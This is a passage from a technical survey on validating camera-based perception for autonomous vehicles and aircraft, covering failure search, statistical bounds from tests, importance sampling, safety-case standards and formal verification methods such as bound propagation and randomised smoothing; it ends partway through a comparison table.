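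If track scenes were chosen at random and 2% of them failed, as in the simulator, 23 runs would have only a 37% chance of including at least one failure. Fremont and colleagues used the search to help choose their runs, which included six failures. Track tests could not reproduce every failure the search found, because one group, in which the pedestrian set off late, was hard to set up with the available equipment.

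Fixed tests also become less informative once every car passes them. In 2016, 20 carmakers pledged to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and NHTSA to fit automatic braking to nearly all their vehicles. ClubAlfa's *Stellantis crosses the finish line as heavy-duty trucks finally get standard AEB* reports that all 20 have now done so. A system could qualify by reducing the car's speed by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph. In 2024 the institute replaced that test with harder, faster ones that include motorcycles and truck trailers. A braking system that met the pledge at 25 mph could still fail at 62 mph or in the dark. A search can vary speed and light together to estimate where failures begin, and a track team can then test on both sides of that boundary.

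## What a search that finds no failure establishes

A single counterexample disproves safety in the simulator, but an empty search leaves infinitely many settings of distance and brightness untested.

Warner and colleagues tested a truck planner that had no collisions in 2,000 runs with random sensor noise but crashed in directed searches. Random testing missed the dangerous noise sequences because they were rare. Any conclusion about untested scenes needs a further assumption, which can concern how the search chose its tests, how quickly the system's behaviour changes from one scene to the next, or what someone has already proved about the system.

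### Clean random tests

Suppose a generator draws scenes independently from a fixed distribution, and the system fails on a share r of them. The chance that n tests all pass is (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is large, a clean run is unlikely. The largest failure rate at which a clean run still has a 5% chance is

$$r_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If n independent tests find no failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/n. The confidence refers to the testing procedure. If the true rate were above 3/n, n tests would find no failure less than 5% of the time.

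| Clean random tests | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |

The truck planner's 2,000 clean runs therefore still allow a crash in about one run in 670.

For large n the bound is close to 3/n, so making it ten times smaller requires ten times as many tests. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, apply this to a target of one failure in a billion runs. Demonstrating that rate takes three billion runs without a failure, or about 95 years at one run per second.

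The formula also holds only if the tester fixes n in advance and counts every result. Suppose a system fails on exactly 0.1% of scenes, and after each failure an engineer makes a repair that has no effect and restarts the count from zero. The system will still eventually pass 2,995 tests in a row, after about 19,000 tests on average. The final test also needs fresh scenes, because repeating the old ones would test a retrained detector on failures it was trained on.

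Testers like to watch the results and stop when they look good enough. Ray and Thakkar allow for this with a confidence sequence, which gives an interval for the failure rate after each test. With 95% probability, all of the intervals contain the true failure rate, so the tester can stop at any point and still have a valid interval.

### Whose failure rate is it?

The bound applies to scenes in the proportions the generator produces. Suppose dusk makes up one in 1,000 of these scenes but a tenth of real driving, and a detector misses every car at dusk. A run of 1,000 random tests has a 37% chance of including no dusk scene. The resulting bound of 0.3% would be correct for the generator's scenes, where the failure rate is only 0.1%, but the detector would fail a tenth of the time on the road.

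Objects that the generator never produces are a worse problem. The generator in the cow experiment never produces deer, so even after a billion tests without a failure, the failure rate on deer could still be anything from 0 to 100%.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check whether a guarantee still applies in a new environment. The method uses recorded data to estimate how likely the perception system is to give each output in each true state. Each estimate is an interval, to allow for the limited amount of data. A model checker, a program that examines all the behaviours of a model, then computes β, the highest chance of breaking the requirement for any probabilities within those intervals.

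The next step is to collect data in the new environment and calculate how likely it is that the true probabilities there lie within the intervals estimated in the original one. Suppose a detector missed 10 of 1,000 cars by day, which gives a 95% interval for its miss rate of about 0.5% to 1.8%. If it misses 30 of 1,000 at night, the night-time rate is almost certainly outside that interval, and the daytime guarantee doesn't apply at night.

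The method guarantees with confidence 1 − γ that the system is safe with probability at least 1 − β, where γ is the probability that the new environment does not fit the model. Peper and colleagues tested it on an artificial waypoint-following task and on a simulated car that climbs a hill using a camera's estimate of its position, neither of which involves traffic. The method also needs data from the new environment, so it can't guarantee safety under lighting that nobody has recorded.

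### Why evenly spaced tests need a different argument

A Halton sequence is deterministic, so every run gives the same points, and (1 − r)ⁿ is not the probability that all n points miss a failing region. If the region lies in a gap between the points, every run misses it.

Evenly spaced tests can limit the size of any single failing region. The 100 Halton tests by Majumdar and colleagues had a dispersion of 0.041, meaning that the largest box containing no test point filled 4.1% of the space. Had all the tests passed, they would have ruled out with certainty any box-shaped failing region larger than that. If 100 random tests all pass, the total failing share is at most 3% with 95% confidence, whatever its shape. The Halton tests would not limit the total in this way, because many small failing regions between the points could add up to far more than 4.1%.

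A tester can restore some randomness by adding the same random offset to every Halton point and wrapping around at the edges. Each point is then equally likely to fall anywhere, so the share of failures is an unbiased estimate of r. However, the points still move together, so their results are not independent. To estimate the uncertainty, the tester needs several sets of points, each with its own random offset.

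### Correcting for a sampler that looks for trouble

An active sampler chooses scenes where it expects failures, so its raw failure rate is usually far higher than the rate on the road. Importance weighting can correct this. If p(x) is the probability density of scene x in real operation and q(x) is its density under the sampler, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, f(x_i)$$

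where f is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass.

Suppose dusk makes up 1% of driving but half of the sampler's 1,000 tests. Each dusk test has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each other test has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If 100 tests fail, all at dusk, the raw failure rate is 10% and the weighted estimate is 0.2%.

If nothing fails, the estimate is zero, and one needs an upper bound. The earlier formula limits the failure rate under the sampler, and converting this to the rate on the road multiplies it by at most the largest weight:

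$$r \leq w_{\max}\,\bigl(1 - 0.05^{1/n}\bigr)$$

In the dusk example, this gives 1.98 × 0.3%, or about 0.6%, twice the bound from 1,000 ordinary random tests, because the sampler ran only half of its tests on the other 99% of driving. A sampler built to find failures can therefore give a weaker overall guarantee when it finds none. If it never tests some part of the space, the weight there is infinite and there is no bound.

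Weights can make the estimated failure rate unreliable even when the sampler finds failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a study of rare outputs from language models, describes how estimates become unstable when a sampler gives too little probability to part of the failure region. Suppose a kind of failure occurs in 0.1% of real driving, but the sampler picks such scenes only 0.001% of the time. A run of 1,000 tests then has a 99% chance of including none of them. If one does appear, its weight is 100, which raises the estimate by 10 percentage points.

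Weighting also requires knowing q, the distribution from which the scenes were drawn. The cross-entropy method draws each batch from an explicit distribution, so q is known. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation has no such distribution because it picks the single most promising scene each time.

### A runway detector with 571 failures in 999 tests

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem for a camera-based runway detector in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*. They searched over two variables, the aircraft's angle of descent and distance from the runway, and rendered the images in X-Plane. They counted an image as a failure if the network missed the runway.

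In each of 333 rounds, the search chose three new scenes: one where the surrogate model's prediction was uncertain, one near the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one where the model predicted that failure was likely. The 999 tests produced 571 failures, a raw rate of 57%.

To estimate the failure rate in operation, Moss and colleagues used the surrogate in place of the detector. They evaluated it on a grid of 500 × 500 scenes and weighted each scene by how likely it is in a real approach:

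$$\hat{r} = \frac{\sum_i p(x_i)\,\hat{g}(x_i)}{\sum_i p(x_i)}$$

Here ĝ is 1 where the surrogate predicts a failure. The result was 0.58%, about a hundredth of the raw rate.

The estimate depends on the surrogate being accurate between the tested points. On three artificial problems with known answers, the estimate was within 1% of the true value, but an isolated failure of the real detector could go unnoticed. The estimate also depends on the assumed distribution of approaches, in which angles centred on 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and shorter distances to the runway were more likely. Moss and colleagues stress that other assumptions could change the result considerably, and recommend learning the distribution from flight data.

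Drawing 999 scenes at random from the same approaches would produce about six failures. This would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.2% to 1.3% for the failure rate, which is wide but does not rely on a surrogate.

The researchers also measured what each kind of choice contributes. They used an artificial problem with two separate failing squares and allowed 90 tests:

| How the search chose scenes | Share of tests that failed | Error in the estimated failure rate, relative to the true rate |
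|---|---|---|
| Uncertain scenes only | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Boundary scenes only | 41.1% | 93.7% |
| Likely failures only | 70.7% | 21.7% |
| All three | 29.8% | 3.6% |

The search that looked only for likely failures found the most, but its estimate of the failure rate was five times less accurate than that of the search that explored uncertain scenes. The search that only refined the boundary did worst, probably because it could settle on one square and miss the other. Finding many failures is therefore weak evidence that a sampler has mapped the whole space accurately.

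### Reaching rare failures in stages

Subset simulation avoids waiting for a rare failure by approaching it through more common events. For a braking system, these could be coming within 10 metres of an obstacle, then within 5 metres, then hitting it:

$$P(\text{hit}) = P(<10)\; P(<5 \mid <10)\; P(\text{hit} \mid <5)$$

If each of the three factors is 10%, the chance of a collision is 0.1%. The tester first uses random scenes to estimate P(<10), the chance of coming within 10 metres. The tester then makes small random changes to the scenes that came within 10 metres, keeping only the changes that stay within that distance, and uses the resulting scenes to estimate the next factor. The same steps are repeated for each remaining factor.

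If the samples were independent, 1,000 tests per stage would give a standard error of about 16% of the true value, and plain random testing would need about 37,000 tests for the same precision. The actual reduction in tests is smaller because scenes made by changing earlier ones resemble each other.

*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that involved practitioners, recommends learning a distribution of scenes from recorded traffic and then using the method for rare but realistic traffic situations. The practitioners already used similar techniques and named the large number of variables in a scene as a key limitation. Perception adds another difficulty, because if a car brakes comfortably until the detector misses an obstacle and then doesn't brake at all, there may be few near misses to guide the search towards the crash.

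*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) gives a weighted estimator whose error bound holds for a finite number of samples. It also notes that common falsification methods usually cover only a limited part of the failure space. The same weighting can apply to road tests. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) discusses skewing a test programme towards conditions that make hazardous behaviour more likely, which produces more informative events from the same amount of driving. A camera team could drive more often into a low sun, provided it knew how common a low sun is in ordinary use.

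A published failure rate is hard to interpret without such details. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that report one without statistical evidence that it reflects real-world outcomes. It also describes a set of 52 scenarios of which only 4 were distinct. The other 48 differed from those 4 only in objects that were irrelevant to the vehicle's driving policy. If all 52 had passed, counting them as independent successes would have greatly overstated the evidence.

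### If the score cannot change too fast

A tester can do without random sampling if there is a known limit on how fast the score changes between scenes. Let s(x) be a score such as the robustness value, with failures below zero, and suppose that for any two scenes

$$|s(x) - s(y)| \leq L\,d(x,y)$$

where d is the distance between them in the feature space. The covering radius h is the greatest distance from any scene to the nearest test. Since the score can fall by at most Lh over that distance,

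$$\min_{x} s(x) \;\geq\; \min_i s(x_i) - Lh$$

Suppose the lowest tested value is 2 metres and h is 0.05. If L is 30 metres per unit, no scene can have a value below 0.5 metres, so the whole space is safe. If L is 50, the lower limit is −0.5 metres and the tests are inconclusive. A finer grid with 13 points per axis would settle whether the space is safe, but would require 2,197 tests for three variables.

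The number of tests grows very quickly with the number of variables. A radius of 0.05 along each axis means that each test covers an interval 0.1 wide, so each axis needs ten points and three variables need 1,000. With its ten continuous variables, 35 backgrounds and 36 models for each of three cars, the 2018 scene generator by Dreossi and colleagues needs

$$10^{10} \times 35 \times 36^3 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{16}$$

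tests. At 1,000 pictures a second, they would take about half a million years. The backgrounds and car models multiply the total because there is no known limit on how much the score changes when a forest replaces a car park. (These figures measure distance by the largest difference along any axis. With straight-line distance, the corners of each cell are farther away, and the covering radius becomes 0.087 for three variables and 0.16 for ten.)

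Finding L is harder than running the tests. In the braking study, Dreossi and colleagues moved the other vehicle sideways by half the range, and the robustness value went from −24.38 to 12.41, so L must be at least 74 metres per unit. With a radius of 0.05, every test would have to leave more than 3.7 metres of clearance to guarantee anything. The true L may be far larger, because comparing tested scenes gives only a lower limit. If the braking switches abruptly when the classifier's label changes, the robustness value jumps and there is no finite L.

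The isolated Inception-v3 error shows that a network can classify some pictures correctly and still fail on a similar one. Among 1,000 lattice points, the network missed the car at a sideways position of 0.1933, a distance of 0.0244 and a brightness of 0.4589, but classified the surrounding pictures correctly. Points in a set of this size are typically about 0.1 apart, so the error could not be inferred from the labels of nearby pictures. If the failing patch filled one part in 5,000 of the cube formed by these three parameters, 1,000 random tests would miss it 82% of the time, and the whole cube would look safe.

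The network's confidence might have fallen gradually towards that point, and the published labels wouldn't show it. But an upper limit on L has to come from analysing the scene generator and the network itself, which is a task for network verification.

### Can falsification become a proof?

Dreossi and colleagues (2017) argue that their framework could also be used for verification. This would require a systematic way to cover the region of uncertainty and a verifier that can prove safety properties for two versions of the system, one with perfect perception and one whose perception is always wrong.

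These conditions are not enough if taken literally. Because of the flicker problem, the proof must also hold for any sequence of detector outputs, which requires a model of the controller and vehicle that a verifier can analyse.

Most of the remaining difficulty is in covering the region. A proof has to divide the region into cells and show that the network's outputs keep the car safe from every starting condition in each cell. Testing many points is not enough, for the reasons above. The camera takes new pictures as the car approaches, so the proof must follow the whole approach, not just the first picture. If the proof fails for a cell, the verifier can split the cell and try again. A cell that contains a real failure will never pass, so the engineers have to repair the system or exclude those conditions from its permitted use. They also have to exclude the conditions in which the car crashes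 even with perfect perception.

With these changes, the argument is sound, and separating the vehicle from the network still saves work. But the result would cover only pictures the scene generator can make. Păsăreanu and colleagues considered a proof for an actual camera infeasible.

A partial proof can be useful if random testing covers the rest. Ray and Thakkar combine the two for ordinary software. In their example, a program receives mostly small numbers, and a fault can occur only for inputs of 50 or more. A solver proves that smaller inputs, which make up 99.43% of use, are safe. The tester draws samples only from the remaining 0.57%. Sampling from all use would put about 174 of every 175 tests on inputs already proved safe.

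If the unproved part has a share w of all scenes, n clean random tests within it give

$$r \leq w\,\bigl(1 - 0.05^{1/n}\bigr)$$

Suppose a proof showed that a braking system is safe with any detector in 85% of scenes. Bounding the overall failure rate at 0.1% would then take about 450 failure-free tests in the other 15%, compared with 2,995 over the whole space.

In Ray and Thakkar's experiments on programs with rare, concentrated failures, the combination needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than plain sampling. When the failure rate was above about 1%, plain sampling took less computation. On 126 standard benchmark programs, the combination determined the exact failure rate for 59, compared with 51 for a method that relied on proofs alone. These were deterministic programs with whole-number inputs, far simpler than a neural network that reads a camera image.

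### Search results in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Search results can support different parts of it, depending on how the search was done.

For road vehicles, the relevant standard is ISO 21448, "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a working camera misses a car in glare. It distinguishes known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones, and developers who follow it must reduce both until the remaining risk is acceptable. Each failure a search finds makes an unknown hazardous scenario known. Engineers can then change the system or restrict where it operates, and keep the scene as a regression test for later versions.

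Unknown scenarios are harder to argue about, but random testing can help estimate how often new causes of failure will appear. If engineers sort the failures from n random tests by cause, and k causes appear exactly once, the chance that the next test reveals a new cause is roughly k/n (the Good–Turing estimate). With 12 such causes in 10,000 tests, the chance is about 0.12%. Like the zero-failure bound, this estimate covers only scenes that the generator can produce. Evidence about objects it cannot produce has to come from real driving, incident reports and monitoring after release.

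ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses AI components in road vehicles more directly. It covers their data, training, testing and monitoring in use, and the safety argument based on this evidence. In aviation, under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning, applicants should define a learned component's operating conditions, show that the data represent them, and provide evidence that its performance carries over to new inputs. A semantic feature space can help to define those conditions, but someone has to justify its ranges and the assumed frequency of each condition.

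A random sample with no failures can support a numerical claim about the remaining risk if the safety case also justifies the distribution of scenes. An active search that finds no failures supports the weaker claim that a particular method with a particular budget did not find a hazard. The rising search times that Dreossi and colleagues reported after retraining are also this weaker kind of evidence. In either case, the record should include the generator, the sampler, the stopping rule and the version of the network, because changing any of them can invalidate the result.

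Certification already makes some use of these methods. Moss and colleagues reported in 2023 that their method was supplementing the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft, alongside the established procedures for aviation software. They also suggested flying some of the simulated landing approaches that are safe to fly, to check whether the detector gives the same results on real images.

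## Methods that prove robustness to lighting and distance changes

Even after many tests, a failure can lie between two tested scenes. Network verification calculates with a whole range of inputs at once, so its result also holds for brightness values in that range that nobody tested. The range is hard to define. If it is too loose, the proof can fail because of images that would never occur in practice, while a range that is too narrow covers few real road conditions.

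### Bound propagation

The basic technique is bound propagation. It gives every pixel a lowest and a highest possible value, works out the lowest and highest value of each neuron in the first layer, and continues layer by layer to the output. If a layer has weights W and bias b, and its inputs have midpoints c and half-widths r, its outputs have

$$c' = Wc + b \qquad\qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where |W| is the matrix W without its minus signs. Most networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and one simply applies it to both ends of each interval. If the lowest possible score of the right class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no input in the range can change the label. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022) puts the cost of the bounds at two passes through the network, which is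 very cheap.

A network with two pixels is enough to show the weakness. Suppose it reports a car when

$$2x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 0.4 > 0$$

With pixel values of 0.6 and 0.4, the score is 0.2. A change in brightness adds the same amount δ to both pixels, so the score becomes 0.2 + 0.5δ. If δ is between −0.1 and 0.1, the score stays between 0.15 and 0.25, and the verifier certifies the picture.

If each pixel has its own interval, 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.5, the half-width of the score is 2 × 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. The score could then be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.55, so the proof fails. To reach −0.15, the first pixel would have to get darker while the second gets brighter, which a uniform change in brightness can't do. The network is robust to this change, but the intervals also include pictures that the change never produces.

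A verifier may return "unknown" only because its bounds are loose, so a failed proof is not a counterexample. A falsifier that reports a failure has found an image that causes it.

### Brightness, contrast and scale

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, keep the shared parameter by writing the change as an extra layer in front of the network. With brightness b and contrast c, each pixel becomes

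$$x' = \min(1, \max(0, (1+c)\,x + b)) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z-1), \qquad z = (1+c)\,x + b$$

The verifier now starts from ranges for two numbers instead of a range for every pixel. It can also split those ranges into pieces and verify each piece separately, which tightens the bounds.

The gain is enormous. The table gives the average change in lightness, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), that each method could certify. One network classifies the small photographs of CIFAR-10, which are 32 × 32 pixels, and the other classifies German traffic signs:

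| How the verifier modelled the change | CIFAR-10 network | Traffic-sign network |
|---|---|---|
| Separate range for each pixel | 0.00043 | 0.0025 |
| Shared lightness parameter | 0.047 | 0.134 |
| Shared parameter, with the range split into pieces | 0.244 | 0.332 |
| Smallest change that fooled the network in a grid search | 0.263 | 0.365 |

The last two rows nearly meet, so very little of the range remains undecided. The networks are small, though, and the one for traffic signs has only four layers of 256 neurons.

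Robustness to distance changes is harder to prove than robustness to brightness changes because resizing an image moves its contents. Each new pixel is a blend of several old ones, and the blend changes with the scale. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) uses several straight pieces to bound the curve that each pixel's value follows as the scale changes. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) uses plain intervals but splits the range of scales into many small slices and processes them in parallel on a graphics card.

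They certified 42.3% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures against a combination of ±1% scaling, ±1 degree of rotation, ±1% contrast and a brightness shift of ±0.001. Each picture took 2.7 seconds, compared with 163 for an earlier verifier. But a brightness shift of 0.001 is only about a quarter of one grey level in an 8-bit picture. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set, they certified 21.3% of the pictures against ±2% scaling alone, using a network that classified 33.1% correctly before any scaling.

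A car 50 metres away looks 2% bigger or smaller if it moves about one metre closer or farther away. A 2% zoom is at best a rough match for this change, because zooming enlarges the whole picture equally, while driving forward enlarges nearby things more than distant ones.

Yang and colleagues also verified a steering network that reads pictures of 66 × 200 pixels. They rotated each picture by up to 2 degrees and computed the range of steering angles that could result. With ordinary training, the range was 180 degrees wide, which covers every possible answer and so proves nothing. When they included the bounds in the training objective, the average width fell to 5.43 degrees, at 0.11 seconds per picture, and the network's ordinary error also fell slightly. Whether a network can be verified therefore depends heavily on whether its developers trained it for verification.

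*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports checking steering networks in under a second, with brightness between 50% and 150% of the original. However, the brightness changes come from randomly altered images, so the method seems only to sample this range, whereas Mohapatra and colleagues cover every value in it.

### Randomised smoothing

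Interval bounds usually get looser with every layer, which makes them hard to use on large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by using only the network's outputs. It makes many copies of a picture, changes the brightness of each at random and runs the network on all of them. It then returns the most common answer, and the guarantee applies to that answer rather than to the original network's.

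Suppose the random shifts follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the whole picture gets brighter by b, the bell curve just moves along by b. For a small b the old and new curves overlap almost completely, so the vote can't change much. If the winning class has at least a share p of the votes, and p is more than a half, it stays the winner as long as

$$|b| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. With σ = 0.4 and p = 0.9, the limit is about 0.51.

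In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to 224 × 224 pixel ImageNet photographs. Their smoothed network classified 70.0% of the test pictures correctly with a certificate covering brightness shifts of up to 40% of the full range. An ordinary network got 74.4% right on unaltered pictures but only 18.4% under their strongest brightness attack. This is probably the best result for lighting on pictures of a realistic size.

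Smoothing worked less well for scaling. It certified 26.4% of the pictures for size changes of up to 30%, which would make a car at 50 metres appear to be between 38 and 71 metres away. The smoothed network's accuracy on unaltered pictures was only 50.8%. Smoothing provided a guarantee but gave worse results in practice, since the smoothed network got 36.4% of pictures right under the strongest scaling attack, while the ordinary network got 49.8%.

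Scaling is difficult partly because resizing a picture twice does not give quite the same pixels as resizing it once. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, and Li and colleagues both had to bound this interpolation error separately. *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to more complicated changes, with slightly lower accuracy for rotation and scaling.

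The certificates have other limitations. Each one holds with 99.9% confidence, because it is based on a finite number of random copies. Computing one took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds per picture on ImageNet. The brightness model also lets pixel values rise above white, where a real camera cuts them off, so the guarantee doesn't cover overexposed pictures. The vehicle itself would have to hold the vote on every picture, which Yang and colleagues estimate would take up to 10,000 runs of the network per picture, or 200,000 a second for a camera that takes 20 pictures a second.

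*CC-Cert* (2021) addresses an easier question, the probability that a random change makes the network misclassify an image. Depending on the setting, it certified 48% to 55% of CIFAR-10 images for brightness changes of up to 40%, and 62% to 70% for contrast. It certified none when both changed together. Dusk changes both at once, so separate certificates for brightness and contrast provide little evidence of robustness at dusk.

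### Moving the camera

A real change of distance comes from moving the camera. For a flat surface, an exact formula called a homography maps each pixel of the new picture to its position in the old one. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to bound each pixel's value over a range of camera positions, then passes the bounds to a verifier.

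For a classifier that decides whether a picture shows a runway, they could certify 16% of the test pictures for camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of one degree. For traffic signs, they tried movements of up to a metre along each axis and rotations of up to 5 degrees, and certified no pictures. The verifier ran out of time on 178 of what should be 600 checks (100 pictures and six kinds of movement), so slowness explains only some of these failures. Training the runway network for robustness, which nobody had done, would probably have helped.

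The formula suits flat surfaces such as road markings, signs and runways. Cars and pedestrians aren't flat, so moving the camera reveals parts that were hidden before. According to Durand and colleagues, smoothing methods for camera motion can handle such scenes but need a point cloud, a dense 3D scan.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a benchmark that is based on scans of indoor objects and uses 32 × 56 pixel images. The benchmark's camera movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a car at 25 metres per second covers in less than half a microsecond.

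### Object detectors

A braking system needs an object's bounding box rather than the single label that a classifier gives. To verify a box, one propagates bounds to its four edges and then finds the lowest intersection over union (IoU) with the ground-truth box that any box within those bounds can have.

Suppose a true box is 100 pixels wide, and the predicted box has the correct top and bottom edges, but its left and right edges can each be off by up to 15 pixels in either direction. The worst possible prediction is 70 pixels wide and lies inside the true box, which gives an IoU of 0.70. Bounding the intersection and the union separately gives a lower figure. The intersection is at least 70 pixels wide and the union at most 130 + 100 − 70 = 160, so the lower bound is 70/160, or 0.44. This is below the usual threshold of 0.5, even though every possible box is above it. As in the two-pixel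 example, the bound is too low because it combines the smallest intersection with a union that can't occur alongside it.

*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) introduced a tighter way to bound IoU and tested it on runway detection and handwritten digits, where it gave more accurate and more stable results than a basic interval version. *LipSSD* (2026) describes work of this kind as limited in scope and not yet applicable to large detectors and datasets. A complete proof also has to cover how a full detector produces a variable number of boxes, discards those with low confidence and merges those that overlap.

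*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses a version of the YOLO detector with a much smaller network and 52 × 52 pixel images. Each image contains 8,112 numbers, compared with 1.8 million in the road images that Dreossi and colleagues used. The network outputs 845 candidate boxes and passes if, after any small change to the pixels, at least one box still predicts the same object with enough confidence. Passing rules out a missed object under this pixel noise, but it doesn't rule out detecting an object that isn't there, and the test doesn't cover changes in lighting or distance.

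Smoothing works on full-size detectors. In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) run a detector on many noisy copies of a picture and take the median of each box coordinate. The median is hard to shift, so they can bound how far the box moves when the picture changes. But the guarantee only covers changes up to a limited total size, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Raising every value by 0.1 in a road picture with 1.8 million values gives a total of 134. Li and colleagues note that semantic changes are generally too large for guarantees of this type.

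All of these results concern one image at a time, so a certificate for a photograph of one road doesn't cover another road. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) states that this local robustness is all that can so far be verified for learned detectors.

### Replacing the camera with an image generator

A braking requirement concerns the whole approach to an obstacle, so a proof has to follow the loop. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) writes it as

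$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t,\ C(P(s_t)))$$

where s is the vehicle's state, such as its speed and distance, P is the camera, C is the network that turns a picture into a command, and f is the vehicle's motion. A verifier can push a range of states through f and C, but it has no formula for the camera.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) trains a generator to produce the camera image for a given state. A few extra inputs, the latent variables, represent whatever in the image the state doesn't determine. Connecting the generator to the controller forms one network with few inputs, so the usual verification tools apply. For a taxiing aircraft, the study proved that the controller keeps it on the runway from a large region of starting states.

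The proof assumes that the generator can produce every picture the camera might take. *Action-Guided Reachability* relaxes this assumption slightly by requiring only that the controller react the same way to the generated picture and the real one, even if their pixels differ. Nobody can prove even this weaker condition for a real camera. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) states that there is no established way to model the range of real-world pictures mathematically.

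Researchers have also tried the approach on emergency braking. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a network estimates distance from front-camera images and a learned controller sets the brakes 20 times a second. Earlier work divided the starting conditions into a 100 × 100 grid and checked every state in each cell with every image the generator could produce. The 2026 paper replaces the generator with a world model but still calls braking the benchmark that "remains open".

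*Abstract Rendering* (2025) uses a 3D scene made of Gaussian splats instead of a learned generator. It computes lower and upper bounds on every pixel over a continuous range of camera positions, which is close to what a proof about distance needs. The guarantee depends on how well the splats match the real scene. The splats normally keep the lighting from the time of recording, so a proof over distance would not cover other lighting, such as evening light.

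### Perception contracts

A perception contract states a limit on the perception error. Researchers can then prove, without modeling images, that the vehicle is safe whenever the error stays within the limit. They check separately that it does.

Take the car from the flicker example, which travels at 15 metres per second and needs 20 metres to stop. Suppose it has to stop at least 5 metres from the obstacle, takes 20 pictures a second, and brakes for good as soon as the estimated distance is 30 metres or less. Braking must start at a true distance of 25 metres or more, and the car moves 0.75 metres between pictures. The contract is therefore

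$$\hat{d} \leq d + 4.25$$

where d is the true distance and d̂ the estimate. The order of the errors doesn't matter as long as every one of them stays within the limit, so the contract also covers an estimate that jumps about. A missed obstacle breaks it, because then there is no estimate at all. An estimate that is too low is safe here, though it would cause false alarms.

The weakest assumption of Păsăreanu and colleagues plays a similar role. The contract is useful because it can be a simple bound that a tester checks picture by picture. Its weakness is that the camera half of the argument rests on this testing, even though the vehicle half is rigorous. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) explains that researchers validate the real perception system against a contract only empirically, from recorded inputs and outputs, because the system depends on its environment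 in ways too complex for a proof.

*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies the method to an aircraft landing and a drone flying through gates, and adjusts the contract using both data and the safety requirement. This also reveals conditions that could break the contract, such as a sun low over the horizon. A falsifier could look for such conditions for the braking car by searching for a picture in which the estimate is more than 4.25 metres too high, so it would not have to simulate a crash for every test.

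### Working from measured error rates

The last approach allows for perception mistakes and computes how often they lead to a failure. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) did this for TaxiNet, the taxiing system that Fremont and colleagues falsified. The study ran the network on 11,108 pictures and divided the plane's sideways position into five zones. In one zone the network was right on 3,440 of 4,084 pictures, which becomes a probability of 0.842 in the model. In the worst zone it was right on 101 of 398. A model checker then combines these probabilities with the plane's motion.

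The result is only as accurate as the numbers in the table. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* reports TaxiNet's errors separately for bright and dark scenes. For one combination of position and heading, the network gave the right answer 964 times in bright scenes and a particular wrong answer 44 times. In dark scenes, it gave the right answer 499 times and the same wrong answer 621 times. A probability computed from the bright-scene table would therefore not be valid for dark scenes.

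The calculation also assumes that an error depends only on the plane's current state, so it underestimates long runs of errors when the errors are concentrated in a few scenes.

### How the proofs compare with falsification

Falsification can handle much larger pictures and more complicated conditions. *Data-driven Verification of DNNs for Object Recognition* (2024) describes a search, despite the word "Verification" in its title, and tests railway pictures of 1920 × 1080 pixels with combinations of rain, fog, snow and blur. Each picture has more than 750 times as many values as one in the YOLO benchmark. A set of 300 pictures took about 20 hours on a graphics card.

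| Method | Example of scale | Changes it can cover | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation | Steering network, 66 × 200 pixels | Those with an exact formula, usually over small ranges | Proof for one picture and every change in the range |
| Randomised smoothing | Classifier, 224 × 224 pixels | Those with a formula, over wider ranges | The same for a vote, with 99.9% confidence |
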